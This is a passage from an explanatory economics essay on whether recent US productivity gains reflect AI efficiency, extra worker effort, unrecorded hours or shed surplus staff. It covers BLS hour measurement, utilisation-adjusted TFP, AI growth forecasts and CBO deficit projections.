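Investors don't reliably reward the layoffs either. Ma's team found that the average share-price reaction to announcements of AI-related cuts was close to zero, although shares in the payments company Block jumped. Goldman's analysts found in 2025 that shares fell an average of 2% after layoff announcements, and more when companies described the cuts as restructuring, according to Slashdot's *Wall Street Has Stopped Rewarding 'Strategic' Layoffs*. Executives may still hope that mentioning AI will make bad news sound better.

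### The people who stay

There is very little direct evidence on how AI-attributed layoffs affect the workload of the people who remain. The closest is an analysis by Ma's team of millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and their tone worsened sharply after a company announced AI layoffs. Fear of losing one's job was the most negative topic by far. Companies whose employees felt better about AI were more productive, and Ma concludes that layoffs offset some of the gain that AI would otherwise bring.

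Employees at a successful company may have better tools and less reason to worry, so the link between their feelings and its productivity doesn't prove that one causes the other. Still, as Ma's explanation suggests, survivors may work less hard after a layoff. Someone who has seen colleagues lose their jobs to AI has a reason to avoid using it, or to keep quiet about the time it saves. Fear could also push people to work harder, though Green's study of British workplaces found no support for that explanation.

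Jiang and colleagues' evidence on downsizing predates most of the layoffs in Goldman's count, and hiring freezes may matter more than layoffs. If a tenth of a team leaves each year and nobody replaces them, 81% of the team remains after two years, and each person has to do 23% more to maintain the team's output. The workload rises without an announcement or a single start date, so researchers can't easily compare the team before and after.

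Steady output soon after a headcount cut doesn't show that AI is doing the work, because the remaining staff may be working longer hours. In the claims office, the work takes 4,000 hours a week, which is 40 hours for each of 100 clerks or 50 for each of 80. On Pencavel's curve for munitions workers, hourly output barely falls at 50 hours. If claims work is similar, 80 clerks could keep up the office's output for months without any automation.

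### Who keeps the gain

In the ten-worker example, the firm pays for 80 fewer hours a week, which saves $2,400 at $30 an hour. Efficiency accounts for 13.6 of those hours, or $408. The other $1,992 comes from the eight remaining workers, $552 through extra effort and $1,440 through unrecorded hours. Their weekly pay hasn't changed, but they now earn about $26 for each hour they actually work.

Labour's share of the firm's income falls by a fifth because the firm pays eight people instead of ten and sells as much as before. The share would fall by the same amount if software did all the work of the two who left and the other eight did the same work as before.

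Labour's share of an economy's output falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than the value of output per hour. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, labour's share of US output was at a record low of 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, when output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.4% and real hourly compensation fell at an annual rate of 3.1%. Part of the fall in real compensation reflects rising consumer prices, which reduce what pay can buy but don't directly change labour's share.

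Indeed Hiring Lab concluded that businesses were getting more from roughly the same amount of labour, rather than pushing staff harder "in a way that shows up as more hours". That qualification does not rule out a faster pace or unrecorded evening work.

Layoffs attributed to AI are too few to explain much of the decline in labour's share. The 208,000 jobs in Goldman's count are roughly 0.15% of employment in US businesses. Even if the people laid off had all earned twice the average wage, none had found other work and their employers had lost no output, labour's share would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

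## What national productivity statistics pick up

US businesses outside farming produced 2.4% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to revised figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Their output rose by 2.6% and hours worked by 0.2%. The productivity gain could reflect AI, but also extra effort, unrecorded hours, new equipment or cuts to surplus staff.

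BLS revises its figures a good deal after publication. Its November release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, gave a smaller gain for the same twelve months. For the third quarter alone, BLS raised its estimate from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, almost entirely because it had better data on output. In March 2026, it also lowered its count of hours for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left its output figures unchanged, so measured productivity rose although nobody's work had changed.

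### How the bureau counts hours

BLS starts with a monthly survey of about 689,000 workplaces, which asks employers how many hours they paid for. For salaried staff, the questionnaire tells employers to report the standard working week, so someone with a 40-hour contract who works until nine every evening still counts as 40 hours. BLS then makes two adjustments under a method that it introduced in November 2022. It subtracts paid leave, using another survey of employers, and adds off-the-clock work, using a survey of about 60,000 households that asks people how long they actually worked in one week of the month:

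hours worked = hours paid × leave ratio × off-the-clock ratio

Between 2006 and 2021, the two ratios averaged 0.928 and 1.043. For every 100 hours employers paid for, people were at work for 92.8 and worked about four more off the clock, for a total of 96.8.

To calculate the off-the-clock ratio, BLS assumes in most cases that full-time salaried staff are paid for no more than 40 hours a week. If one of the eight workers in the ten-worker example reported working 46 hours, BLS would count six of them as off the clock. If she reported 40, the six hours would be missing from the national figures as well as from her firm's payroll. She could easily leave them out if she had worked them in short pieces, such as a few prompts after dinner. BLS also assumes that hourly workers never work off the clock, so it would not count the unpaid time a call-centre agent on hourly pay spends reading messages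 at home.

Researchers who compared the household survey with time diaries found that reported hours were accurate on average, but that people with more education overstated their hours and people with less understated them. The count of unpaid office work could therefore be too high or too low.

Unrecorded work can inflate productivity growth only while its share of total hours is rising. Before November 2022, BLS missed all the off-the-clock work of salaried staff below management level, about 24% of employees. The method it adopted that month raised its estimate of total hours by about 3% but hardly changed the growth rate of hours between 2007 and 2019.

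There was little sign up to 2021 that unpaid off-the-clock work was growing. The off-the-clock ratio fell from 1.049 in 2006 to 1.040 at the end of 2019, while laptops and smartphones made it much easier to work at home. It dropped further in the pandemic and stayed below 1.04 through 2021. Either people were doing less unpaid work, or they were leaving more of it out of their survey answers. These figures end a year before ChatGPT appeared.

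### How many hidden hours it would take

The recorded working week seems to have stayed about the same length, because total hours grew at about the same rate as employment. Employment grew by roughly 0.3% a year, based on the San Francisco Fed's figure of an average of 44,300 jobs added a month in the six months to July 2026.

Unreported hours could still inflate measured productivity growth. Salaried staff are about 39% of US employees. If each of them worked one more hour a week and left it out of the survey, true hours would be about 1% higher than recorded hours. From early 2023 to the middle of 2026, output per hour grew by 2.5% a year, one percentage point faster than between 2005 and 2022. Unreported hours could account for all of that extra growth only if, by the middle of 2026, salaried staff were working over three hours a week more than in early 2023 and reporting none of the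 increase.

That is hard to believe. Jiang and colleagues' more credible estimate from time diaries, which include evening work, was about one extra hour a week for a large difference in exposure to AI. One unrecorded hour a week for every salaried worker would account for about 0.3 points of the one-point pickup.

A faster pace of work could raise measured productivity more, and with a smaller change to the working day. One extra percentage point of productivity growth a year since early 2023 adds up to about 3.3%, which is equivalent to working through 16 minutes of rest in an eight-hour day. ActivTrak's logs show that time away from productive software fell by 28 minutes a day between 2023 and 2025, though that doesn't prove that people worked harder. A change in pace large enough to matter nationally could be too small for most people to notice, and it wouldn't show up in any count of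 hours worked.

### Estimating effort from the length of the week

Economists can estimate effort indirectly. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) publishes a quarterly series using a method that Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball devised in 2006. The method estimates how much of the growth in total factor productivity comes from heavier use of existing workers and machines, and subtracts that part.

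A factory with a sudden rush of orders can ask its people to work faster, keep them later or run its machines for longer. Each of these becomes more expensive the further the factory pushes it, so a manager who wants to keep costs down will do some of all three. Statisticians can't see the faster pace, but they can see the longer hours. They therefore use changes in hours per worker to infer the rest:

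growth in utilisation = β × growth in hours per worker, relative to trend

growth in technology = growth in TFP − growth in utilisation

Basu, Fernald and Kimball estimated β from past changes in demand unrelated to technology, such as those that followed jumps in oil prices or military spending. If an industry's β is 1.5 and its hours per worker rise 1% above trend while TFP rises 2%, the method attributes 1.5 points of the TFP growth to heavier use and the remaining 0.5 points to technology.

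The method depends on hours and effort rising together. They often do in an ordinary boom, but an AI tool can change one without the other. In the ten-worker example, the payroll shows a 40-hour week both before and after the tool arrives, so the method makes no correction. It attributes the whole 16% rise in measured TFP to better technology, although the true improvement in technology was 2.3%.

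The correction would have gone the wrong way in Marx's Preston mill, where the weavers worked harder after the owner shortened the day. A statistician using hours per worker to measure effort would have inferred that the weavers had slackened, and would have attributed an even larger improvement to the looms, which had not changed.

The corrected series also misses any efficiency gain that people take as leisure on the job. If hours lengthen for a reason unrelated to effort, such as fewer people taking leave, the formula still counts the longer hours as a sign of faster work and subtracts too much.

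Utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity is useful for separating changes in technology from the business cycle, but it is a poor test of whether AI makes people work harder in the same number of hours.

### The pickup since 2023

The San Francisco Fed's September 2026 analysis divides growth in output per hour between its main sources. The figure for investment and utilisation in the earlier period is approximate, because the bank says only that their contribution has nearly doubled. The last row is the remainder, which consists mostly of changes in the skill and experience of the workforce.

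| Contribution to annual growth | 2005 to 2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Investment and heavier use of workers and machines | about 0.7 points | 1.3 points |
| TFP, adjusted for utilisation | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Skill and experience | about 0.3 points | about 0.5 points |

More than half of the pickup in productivity growth came from investment and heavier use, and only about a fifth came from total factor productivity (TFP). During the computer and internet boom of 1996 to 2004, output per hour grew by 3.3% a year and TFP by about 2%, so the recent period looks much less like a surge in technology than that boom did.

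The 1.3 points combine investment and heavier use, and only heavier use can involve harder work. The September analysis doesn't separate the two, but the bank's quarterly TFP figures do for the most recent year. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, output per hour grew by about 2.0%. Heavier use contributed about 1.5 points and more equipment and skill contributed about 0.9, while utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%.

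By this estimate, more intensive use of workers and machines accounted for about three-quarters of a year's productivity growth. This is the strongest support in national statistics for the idea that effort lies behind the recent gains, but it is limited because "utilisation" includes machines running for more hours as well as people working faster. The bank also inferred the figure from the length of the working week rather than measuring effort, and the rise in utilisation may have nothing to do with AI.

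The estimate is also surprisingly high for a year in which total hours and employment grew at about the same rate. This may be partly because the method compares each industry with its own trend. If hours per worker in an industry have been falling for years and then level off, the change counts as a rise in effort under the formula.

The quarterly figures vary too much to support a firm conclusion about any single year. Utilisation-adjusted TFP grew at an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 and shrank at an annual rate of 2.19% in the second quarter of 2026. American businesses are very unlikely to have lost know-how that quickly, so the more likely reason is an error in the estimates of output, hours or utilisation. If the bank has overstated utilisation, it has understated technology by the same amount.

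### A test for a new era of growth

Productivity growth is so erratic that a few good years can be luck. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (May 2026) uses a statistical model to assess whether the recent figures indicate a lasting change. The model assumes that the economy is in either a high-growth or a low-growth regime, that each usually lasts for years, and that quarterly growth varies around the regime's average. It uses past growth to calculate the probability that the economy is now in the high-growth regime.

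Using data to the end of 2025, the researchers put that probability at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on utilisation-adjusted TFP. They concluded that neither was strong evidence of a new era. They attributed the difference to investment, which gives workers better tools without making the economy as a whole more efficient. But their TFP series also leaves out heavier use of workers and machines, which labour productivity includes, so some of the gap could come from extra effort.

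The researchers were still cautiously optimistic. They reran the model with data only up to 1997, when the internet boom had begun but few economists were sure of it. The results were again more hopeful with labour productivity than with TFP, and the boom turned out to be real. However, one earlier boom is limited evidence, and the same pattern would appear whenever firms invest heavily or work their staff harder, whether or not a boom follows.

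Figures published since May show that utilisation-adjusted TFP fell at an annual rate of more than 2% in both of the first two quarters of 2026, which would probably lower the 21%. But they also show a 4.9% rise in labour productivity in the third quarter, the largest since 2020, which would probably raise the 57%.

### Surplus staff and overwork

The economist Philip Luck attributes most of the pickup to labour hoarding in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published in July 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Luck thinks firms kept too many people in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover faster than it did, and have been shedding the surplus since. He worries that government budget forecasts have begun to rely on AI for growth that may not last.

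Luck starts with an accounting exercise, which shows that growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year compared with 2013 to 2019, while output growth hardly changed. The slowdown is large enough to account for the entire pickup in measured total factor productivity (TFP) and leave a slightly negative remainder for technology. He also cites the San Francisco Fed's utilisation-adjusted TFP, which grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%.

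The accounting can't show why output held up with so little extra labour. New technology would produce the same figures if it let firms meet demand without hiring. Luck accepts this but points out that capital growth had also slowed, which one would not expect if firms were replacing people with machines. His finding is consistent with the larger contribution from investment in the San Francisco Fed's figures, because capital per hour grows faster when growth in hours slows by more than growth in capital.

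Luck also compares the present with earlier booms. Between 1995 and 2000, output grew by about 5% a year, above its usual 3%, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2009, productivity jumped because firms cut labour faster than output fell. Luck thinks today looks like 2009. The San Francisco Fed's researchers see a resemblance to the 1990s because they compare the two measures of productivity with each other, while Luck looks at output and hours. He overstates his case when he writes that hours are now falling. According to the BLS, total hours have grown by 0.4% a year since the end of 2019 and were slightly higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

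His best evidence comes from differences between industries. He estimated how much each industry had held on to workers through 2021, and found that the biggest hoarders had the sharpest slowdown in hours from 2022 onwards. He then tried six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of them predicted where hours slowed or where productivity accelerated. When he put hoarding and an AI measure into the same regression, hoarding still predicted the slowdown in hours, but the AI measure did not.

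These results are good evidence that AI had not transformed whole industries by 2024, when the detailed productivity data end. They provide little evidence about AI agents, which came later, or about gains in particular firms. In November 2026 BLS released its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025, so researchers can now repeat the test with one more year of data.

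Even if Luck is right, Americans aren't necessarily overworked. Suppose an office has 100 people but only enough work for 90, so each works at 90% of the normal pace. If ten leave, output per hour rises by 11% and everyone who remains works at the normal pace. In the equation Y = A × E × H × N, the whole gain comes from effort (E) rather than efficiency (A), but the office has only lost its slack. If 15 leave instead, output per hour rises by almost 18%, and the remaining 85 must work about 6% faster than normal. A national statistician would see a productivity gain in both cases but couldn't tell how much came from removing slack and how much from overwork. Luck's regressions can't separate the two either, since they show which industries cut back but not whether they cut too far.

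Growth in hours may also have slowed because fewer people were available to hire. US unemployment has stayed in a narrow range since late 2024 even as job growth dwindled, which the San Francisco Fed takes as a sign that demand for workers and the supply of them have slowed together. In that case, firms that couldn't find the staff they wanted would have had to ask more of the staff they had. But a shortage should also have led employers to bid up wages, and real hourly compensation rose by only 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while labour's share of output fell to a new low of 52.7%. A general shortage also doesn't explain Luck's pattern across industries well, unless it happened to be worst where firms had hoarded the most workers.

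### Industries that use AI most

The San Francisco Fed also found no clear link between AI and productivity growth when it compared industries. Professional services, information, finance and education have the highest rates of AI adoption. Professional services' contribution to national productivity growth rose more than any other industry's between the pre-pandemic period and 2024 and 2025, but the contributions of the other three did not grow faster.

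Research by the Kansas City Fed found that between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity grew faster in industries where more firms used AI. An extra ten percentage points of adoption went with about two points more growth a year, although adoption explained only 19% of the differences between industries. But it explained less than 3% of the differences in how much industries' contributions to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution had risen by more than that of the information sector, where far more firms use AI.

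The Kansas City and CSIS results conflict less than they seem to. Information companies had fast productivity growth long before generative AI, and they adopted it early. An industry like this creates a correlation between AI adoption and the *level* of productivity growth even if AI has added nothing. Luck looked for an acceleration in growth, which is a better test of whether a new technology has made a difference.

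The Kansas City researchers also found that a small group of industries accounted for the gains. When they ranked industries from the weakest contributor to the strongest and added up the contributions, the total stayed below zero until they had included about 64% of the economy. A general increase in the pace of American work would be more likely to raise productivity across most industries. However, the concentration does not prove that technology caused the gains, because surplus staff may also have been concentrated in a few industries.

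The largest recent gain is in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (October 2026) reported that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy. The sector's average since 2010 was 7.7%.

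This figure is output per worker, so longer days would raise it. If the average information worker's week had grown from 40 hours to just over 42, that alone would account for the difference between 13.7% and the usual 7.7%. There is no direct evidence that this happened across the sector, but it would be a modest change by the standards of the AI companies people describe in interviews. Output per hour would show how much recorded overtime contributed.

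The sector also sells AI, which complicates the comparison. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, report that AI model producers have grown fast enough to account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A data centre that rents out computing power brings in a lot of revenue with very few employees. Output per worker in the information sector could therefore rise sharply because customers are buying AI, even if nobody in the sector uses it to work faster or works any harder.

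Carollo and his co-authors, who work for the Federal Reserve Board, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the pickup in productivity seems to have begun before generative AI spread. They expect large effects eventually. They published the paper in November 2026 but finished most of the analysis in June, so it doesn't account for the strong third quarter.

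Their point about timing also applies to effort. If productivity sped up before people had AI tools, AI can't have started the pickup by making people more efficient or by making them work harder or longer. It could still have kept the pickup going in either way.

### Investment that the statistics miss

Weak TFP figures don't prove that AI has had little effect. They may come from the early, low part of the productivity J-curve, which Syverson described with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. Economists call what firms build through training and reorganisation intangible capital.

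Suppose ten people work 400 hours a week and make 1,000 units. For a year they spend a tenth of their time learning to use an AI tool and rearranging their work around it, so they make 900 units a week. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although they have been building something useful. When they return to full production, they make 1,100 units a week, and measured productivity rises by 22% in a single year. That is only 10% above the starting point, and part of that gain is a return on the time they invested.

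For the economy as a whole, the error in measured TFP growth is roughly:

(share of intangible capital in inputs × its growth) − (share of intangible investment in output × its growth)

Suppose both shares are 5%. Early on, firms might increase their intangible investment by 20% a year while their intangible stock grows by only 5%. The error would be 0.25 − 1.0 percentage points, so measured TFP growth would be 0.75 points too low. Later, investment might grow by 2% and the stock by 10%, making measured growth 0.4 points too high. Correcting an early error of this hypothetical size would turn the San Francisco Fed's 0.4% fall in utilisation-adjusted TFP into a small rise.

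Productivity gains from new technology have been slow to appear in the statistics before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", as Bove (2026) recalls in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, and the gains appeared in the following decade. According to a Federal Reserve research note (2026), a technology usually improves and gets cheaper first, then firms adopt it and invest, and only then does national productivity rise. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson himself speaks of "creating the potential" for massive gains.

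The J-curve explanation is hard to disprove because disappointing figures can always count as the bottom of the curve. Bove describes an Atlanta Fed survey in which about 750 executives reported larger productivity gains from AI than the researchers could find in measures such as company revenue. The Atlanta Fed attributed the gap to output that had yet to arrive. But the executives may have been wrong, like the developers in METR's first trial who thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. To distinguish delayed output from mistaken reports, researchers would need to measure the intangible investment directly, for example by asking firms how many hours they spend on training and reorganisation.

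Unrecorded hours could also conceal the dip in the J-curve. At the Berkeley company, people experimented with AI in the evening and at lunch. If staff learn the tools and rebuild their routines in their own time, production doesn't fall while they do it, and the firm's records show no investment. When the benefits arrive, the statistics attribute the return on those unrecorded hours to the technology.

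The competing explanations predict different futures. If firms have been building intangible capital, total factor productivity should accelerate over the next few years. If they have been releasing surplus staff, growth in output per hour should slow once the surplus is gone, but its level should hold. If people have been working harder than they can sustain, some of the gain should reverse.

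## How the error enters forecasts of automation and growth

Forecasts of what AI will add to economic growth usually start with studies of particular tasks, such as answering customers or drafting letters. If people in those studies saved time partly by working harder, the forecast counts the effect of their extra effort as a gain from AI and extends that gain to millions of workers who may not keep up the same pace. If they spent some of the saved time resting, the forecast is too low.

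### From a task study to a ten-year forecast

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a formula that several later forecasts have borrowed:

gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The calculation is a version of Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result about how a gain in one part of the economy adds to the total. If AI cuts the cost of 5% of all work by 20%, total costs fall by 1%, and the same inputs produce about 1% more.

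Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the tasks in the economy, and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He took an average labour saving of 27% from early studies of call-centre workers and writing tasks. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of such tasks, so this saving cuts their total cost by 15.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

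If a third of the 27% saving came from people working harder, the tool itself saved only 18%. If people instead rested for a third of the time the tool saved them, the studies measured only two-thirds of the true saving, which was 40.5%.

| Case | Labour saving due to the tool | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The studies measured it correctly | 27% | 0.70% |
| A third of the measured saving was extra effort | 18% | 0.47% |
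| People rested in a third of the true saving | 40.5% | 1.06% |

The highest forecast is more than twice the lowest, although all three start from studies that reported the same 27%. Nobody has shown that a third is the right fraction in either direction. The writing tasks were short, and people may work harder for an hour in an experiment than they would all year. In a call centre, a gain in problems solved per hour could come partly from shorter pauses between customers. Random assignment can show that a tool caused a gain, but not whether the gain came from efficiency or effort.

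The right correction also depends on what the forecast is for. An estimate of how good the technology is should count the time it saves, even if workers spend that time resting. A GDP forecast should leave that time out unless workers are likely to give up the rest, and should include the output from extra effort for as long as workers can keep it up.

### Forecasts with higher inputs

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two factors but assumes that AI affects a wider range of occupations, and more intensely. It puts the gain at 1.5% by 2035, about twice Acemoglu's figure.

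*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which reports experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, forecasts a gain of almost 20% over ten years, about 28 times Acemoglu's forecast. It multiplies the 19.9% of tasks that AI could affect by a productivity boost of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%. The larger boost accounts for a factor of 6.5. The remaining factor of 4.3 comes from counting all of these tasks, not just the 23% of them that Acemoglu thought firms could profitably automate.

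If a third of the reported saving comes from extra effort, Acemoglu's forecast falls by about a quarter of a percentage point and the 20% forecast falls by almost seven points. The same error therefore matters much more for forecasts that AI will transform the economy.

The larger error in the 20% estimate is that it treats a 175% productivity gain as a 175% cut in labour costs. A worker who becomes 175% more productive does 2.75 times as much in an hour, which cuts the labour cost of each task by 64%. With 64% in the formula, the gain is about 7%. Even if AI did all the labour in those tasks at no cost, total costs would fall by only 11%, and TFP would rise by about 13%. A gain of 20% would require firms and customers to shift heavily towards what AI had made cheaper. The 175.1% is also a projection for the middle of the decade, not a measured result.

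Acemoglu's forecast may be much too low for other reasons. His 27% figure comes from chatbots and assistants far less capable than the agents of 2026. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the formula leaves out the most important ways AI could affect growth, above all by speeding up research. In the other direction, Acemoglu argued that the early studies covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI, as the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains. These disagreements affect the forecast far more than any plausible correction for effort. Forecasters should still make the correction, but it can't show whether AI's effect on growth will be small or very large.

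### One-off gains projected forward

The formula gives a rise in the level of productivity, but many people forecast by extending a growth rate. Suppose output per hour is 100 today. If it keeps growing at 2.5% a year, the US average since early 2023, it will reach 128 in ten years. At 1.5% a year, the average from 2005 to 2022, it will reach 116. If all of the faster growth came from extra effort and people return to their old pace of work, it will reach about 112.

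Harder work and better tools each raise productivity once, but toolmakers can release another improvement next year, while people can't keep working harder every year. An extra percentage point of annual growth since early 2023 is equivalent to workers giving up about 16 minutes of rest in an eight-hour day. Sustaining that rate for ten more years through harder work would mean giving up about 50 minutes more.

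Releasing surplus staff also raises productivity only once, because a firm can't dismiss the same idle people again. Philip Luck compares today with 2009 in an analysis for CSIS. A forecaster who had extended that year's jump in productivity for a decade would have predicted a boom that never came.

### Staff cuts and longer hours as evidence

A forecaster can also misjudge the share of tasks that AI affects by inferring it from layoffs. The insurer that dismissed 20 of its 100 clerks still settled as many claims. If software does the work of only five clerks, the remaining 80 must each work 47.5 hours a week instead of 40 to do the rest. A forecaster who saw only the staff numbers would conclude that AI had automated 20% of the work instead of 5%, and would forecast four times the gain.

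The forecaster might then expect another cut of a fifth the following year. If the software has not improved, the remaining 64 clerks would each need to work more than 59 hours a week. At some point the firm would have to hire people back, as some employers in the Careerminds survey did. The forecast would be wrong even though the original figures on staff and output were correct.

Layoffs can also make automation look smaller than it is, because some firms automate work and simply stop hiring.

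If people in occupations exposed to AI work more, as Jiang and colleagues found in American time diaries, a forecaster may draw the opposite conclusion about jobs, that AI increases the demand for human labour and will keep doing so. This inference has a respectable theory behind it. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2019 that automation takes tasks away from workers but also raises productivity and creates new tasks in which people have an advantage, and that its effect on the demand for labour depends on which of these forces is stronger.

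But hours per person can rise while demand for labour falls. In the ten-worker example, hours per person rose by 15%, but the firm's total hours fell by 8%. Job forecasters should therefore look at total hours across everyone who could do the work, including those who lost their jobs.

The extra work may also be temporary, since work that exists because AI makes mistakes will shrink if AI makes fewer of them. If an engineer works late to check what several agents wrote, she does so because people are still better at checking, and that could change. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people already comment on a smaller share of code changes than they used to, and AI reviewers cover most changes.

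Some human work may last much longer. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but tasks are poor substitutes for each other. In the model, labour improves slowly and so holds back the rest of the economy. If people are a bottleneck, one would expect employers to pay more for each hour actually worked. In the ten-worker example, true hourly pay fell from $30 to about $26, which suggests pressure on staff rather than a shortage of them. Jiang and colleagues found higher hourly wages in the occupations that AI helped most, so their evidence fits lasting demand for human work better than the example does.

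### The Congressional Budget Office's adjustment for AI

An error in measured TFP can also affect government budgets. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, estimates how much the economy can produce mainly from the potential labour force, the services of the capital stock and potential TFP, as CBO (2025) explained in a presentation on its methods. In a growth model of this type:

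growth in output = growth in TFP + α × growth in capital + (1 − α) × growth in labour

Here α is capital's share of income, about a third. If a forecaster overstates TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points, forecast output growth is at first 0.1 points too high. The error can eventually reach 0.15 points, because a larger economy also invests more.

CBO tries to forecast potential output, which its *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) defines as what the country could produce with labour and capital "employed at their maximum sustainable rates". A burst of effort that people can't keep up shouldn't count under this definition, but CBO would have to identify it from statistics that don't record effort.

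According to Luck, CBO first added an adjustment for AI to its main forecast in February 2026. In its summary of that forecast, CBO lists "faster productivity growth as generative artificial intelligence (AI) is more widely adopted" among the forces that will affect growth in later years. It expects slow growth of the labour supply to work against this. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts the AI boost at 0.1 percentage points from 2026 to 2036, a cautious assumption by the standards of AI forecasts. The boost would make output about 1% higher by 2036, slightly more than the 0.7% TFP gain from Acemoglu's formula.

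### What a misreading could add to borrowing

Luck estimates the budget risk from CBO's finding that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes the federal deficit by roughly $300 billion over ten years. The size is plausible. CBO's deficit figures imply that the economy will produce about $46 trillion in 2036. Output 1% higher that year would add about $460 billion, of which the government would collect around $80 billion at the tax rates CBO expects. Including the smaller amounts from earlier years, the extra revenue would total about $400 billion over the decade. Faster growth would also raise interest rates and some benefits, which could reduce the improvement in the deficit to about $300 billion.

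Luck's larger figures follow from the same ratio. He expects about $1.1 trillion in extra borrowing if half of the recent slowdown in labour growth reverses, and about $2.2 trillion if all of it does. Dividing each figure by $300 billion shows how large an error in productivity growth it requires.

| Case | Productivity growth too high by | Extra borrowing over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds nothing to productivity | 0.1 points a year | $0.3 trillion |
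| Half of the labour slowdown reverses | 0.37 points a year | $1.1 trillion |
| All of the labour slowdown reverses | 0.73 points a year | $2.2 trillion |

The AI adjustment accounts for about a seventh of the $2.2 trillion. The full amount would appear only if CBO had also built another 0.63 points of temporary productivity growth into its forecast.

CBO assumes that productivity will grow faster than it did over the past decade, so its forecast probably includes some of the recent pickup, but clearly not all of it. CBO (2026) expected the economy to grow by 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028 while employers added 31,000 to 42,000 jobs a month. That is employment growth of 0.2% to 0.3% a year, so output per worker would grow by about 1.5% a year. This figure covers the whole economy, including government, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.4% for output per hour in business that Luck cites.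 CBO also expects economic growth to slow after 2030, as productivity rises more slowly.

Another problem with the $2.2 trillion figure is that CBO's ratio applies when productivity changes and nothing else does. In Luck's scenario, hiring returns to normal, so hours would grow faster while productivity grew more slowly. Suppose output grows by 2.7% a year because productivity grows by 2.4% and hours by 0.3%. If productivity growth falls to 1.7% and growth in hours rises to 1.0%, output still grows by 2.7%, and the government collects about as much tax as before. Luck's figures show this kind of offset since 2019, with less labour, more productivity and almost unchanged output growth.

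The offset would fail if employers couldn't find more workers. This is a realistic worry because CBO expects the labour force to grow slowly as a result of ageing and lower immigration. Luck's main warning is that Washington is counting on AI to make up for immigration and trade policies that reduce growth. The $2.2 trillion is therefore a reasonable upper figure for the effect of misreading the productivity data. It equals about 9% of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) gives for the decade.

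The ratio applies more directly if people have been working harder than if firms have been shedding surplus staff. When tired people slow down, output falls, and no new hours make up the loss unless their employers hire.

CBO may also have assumed too small a boost from AI. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, said that if he were writing a forecast now he would "put in a bigger boost from artificial intelligence", according to Columbia Gorge News. In the harshest case that he and his co-authors modelled, workers lose their jobs permanently and almost all income moves to the owners of capital, yet federal debt is 49 percentage points of GDP lower than in the baseline. Elmendorf added that this case assumes the government does nothing to help the people affected, which he neither expects nor recommends.

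Another $2.2 trillion figure runs in the opposite direction, and readers could easily confuse the two. Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) examines how a large rise in productivity would affect the budget, and Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, reported its result as a possible $2.2 trillion reduction in the deficit. Longer lives, a shrinking labour force and an AI arms race could offset part of the saving.

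The gap between official growth forecasts is larger than either the AI adjustment or Luck's error. The administration expects growth of 3.0% a year, according to AEI, while CBO expects 1.8%. By CBO's ratio, the gap would be worth about $3.6 trillion if productivity had to supply all of it. Jason Ma (2026) reported in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone* that CBO's director thinks it is "probably not plausible" for a strong economy alone to steady the debt, which would take growth of 5% to 6%.

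### Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts of very fast growth often rely on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. Claims of this kind need the same check as claims about office productivity, because AI laboratories have also added staff, computing power and very long working weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that progress depends equally on research work and computing power:

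rate of progress = √(work × computing power)

Work is again A × E × H × N. If a laboratory has 50% more computing power and its researchers work 20% longer, progress speeds up by 34% even if efficiency doesn't change. A manager who credited this speedup to AI assistants would be making the same mistake as the ten-worker firm.

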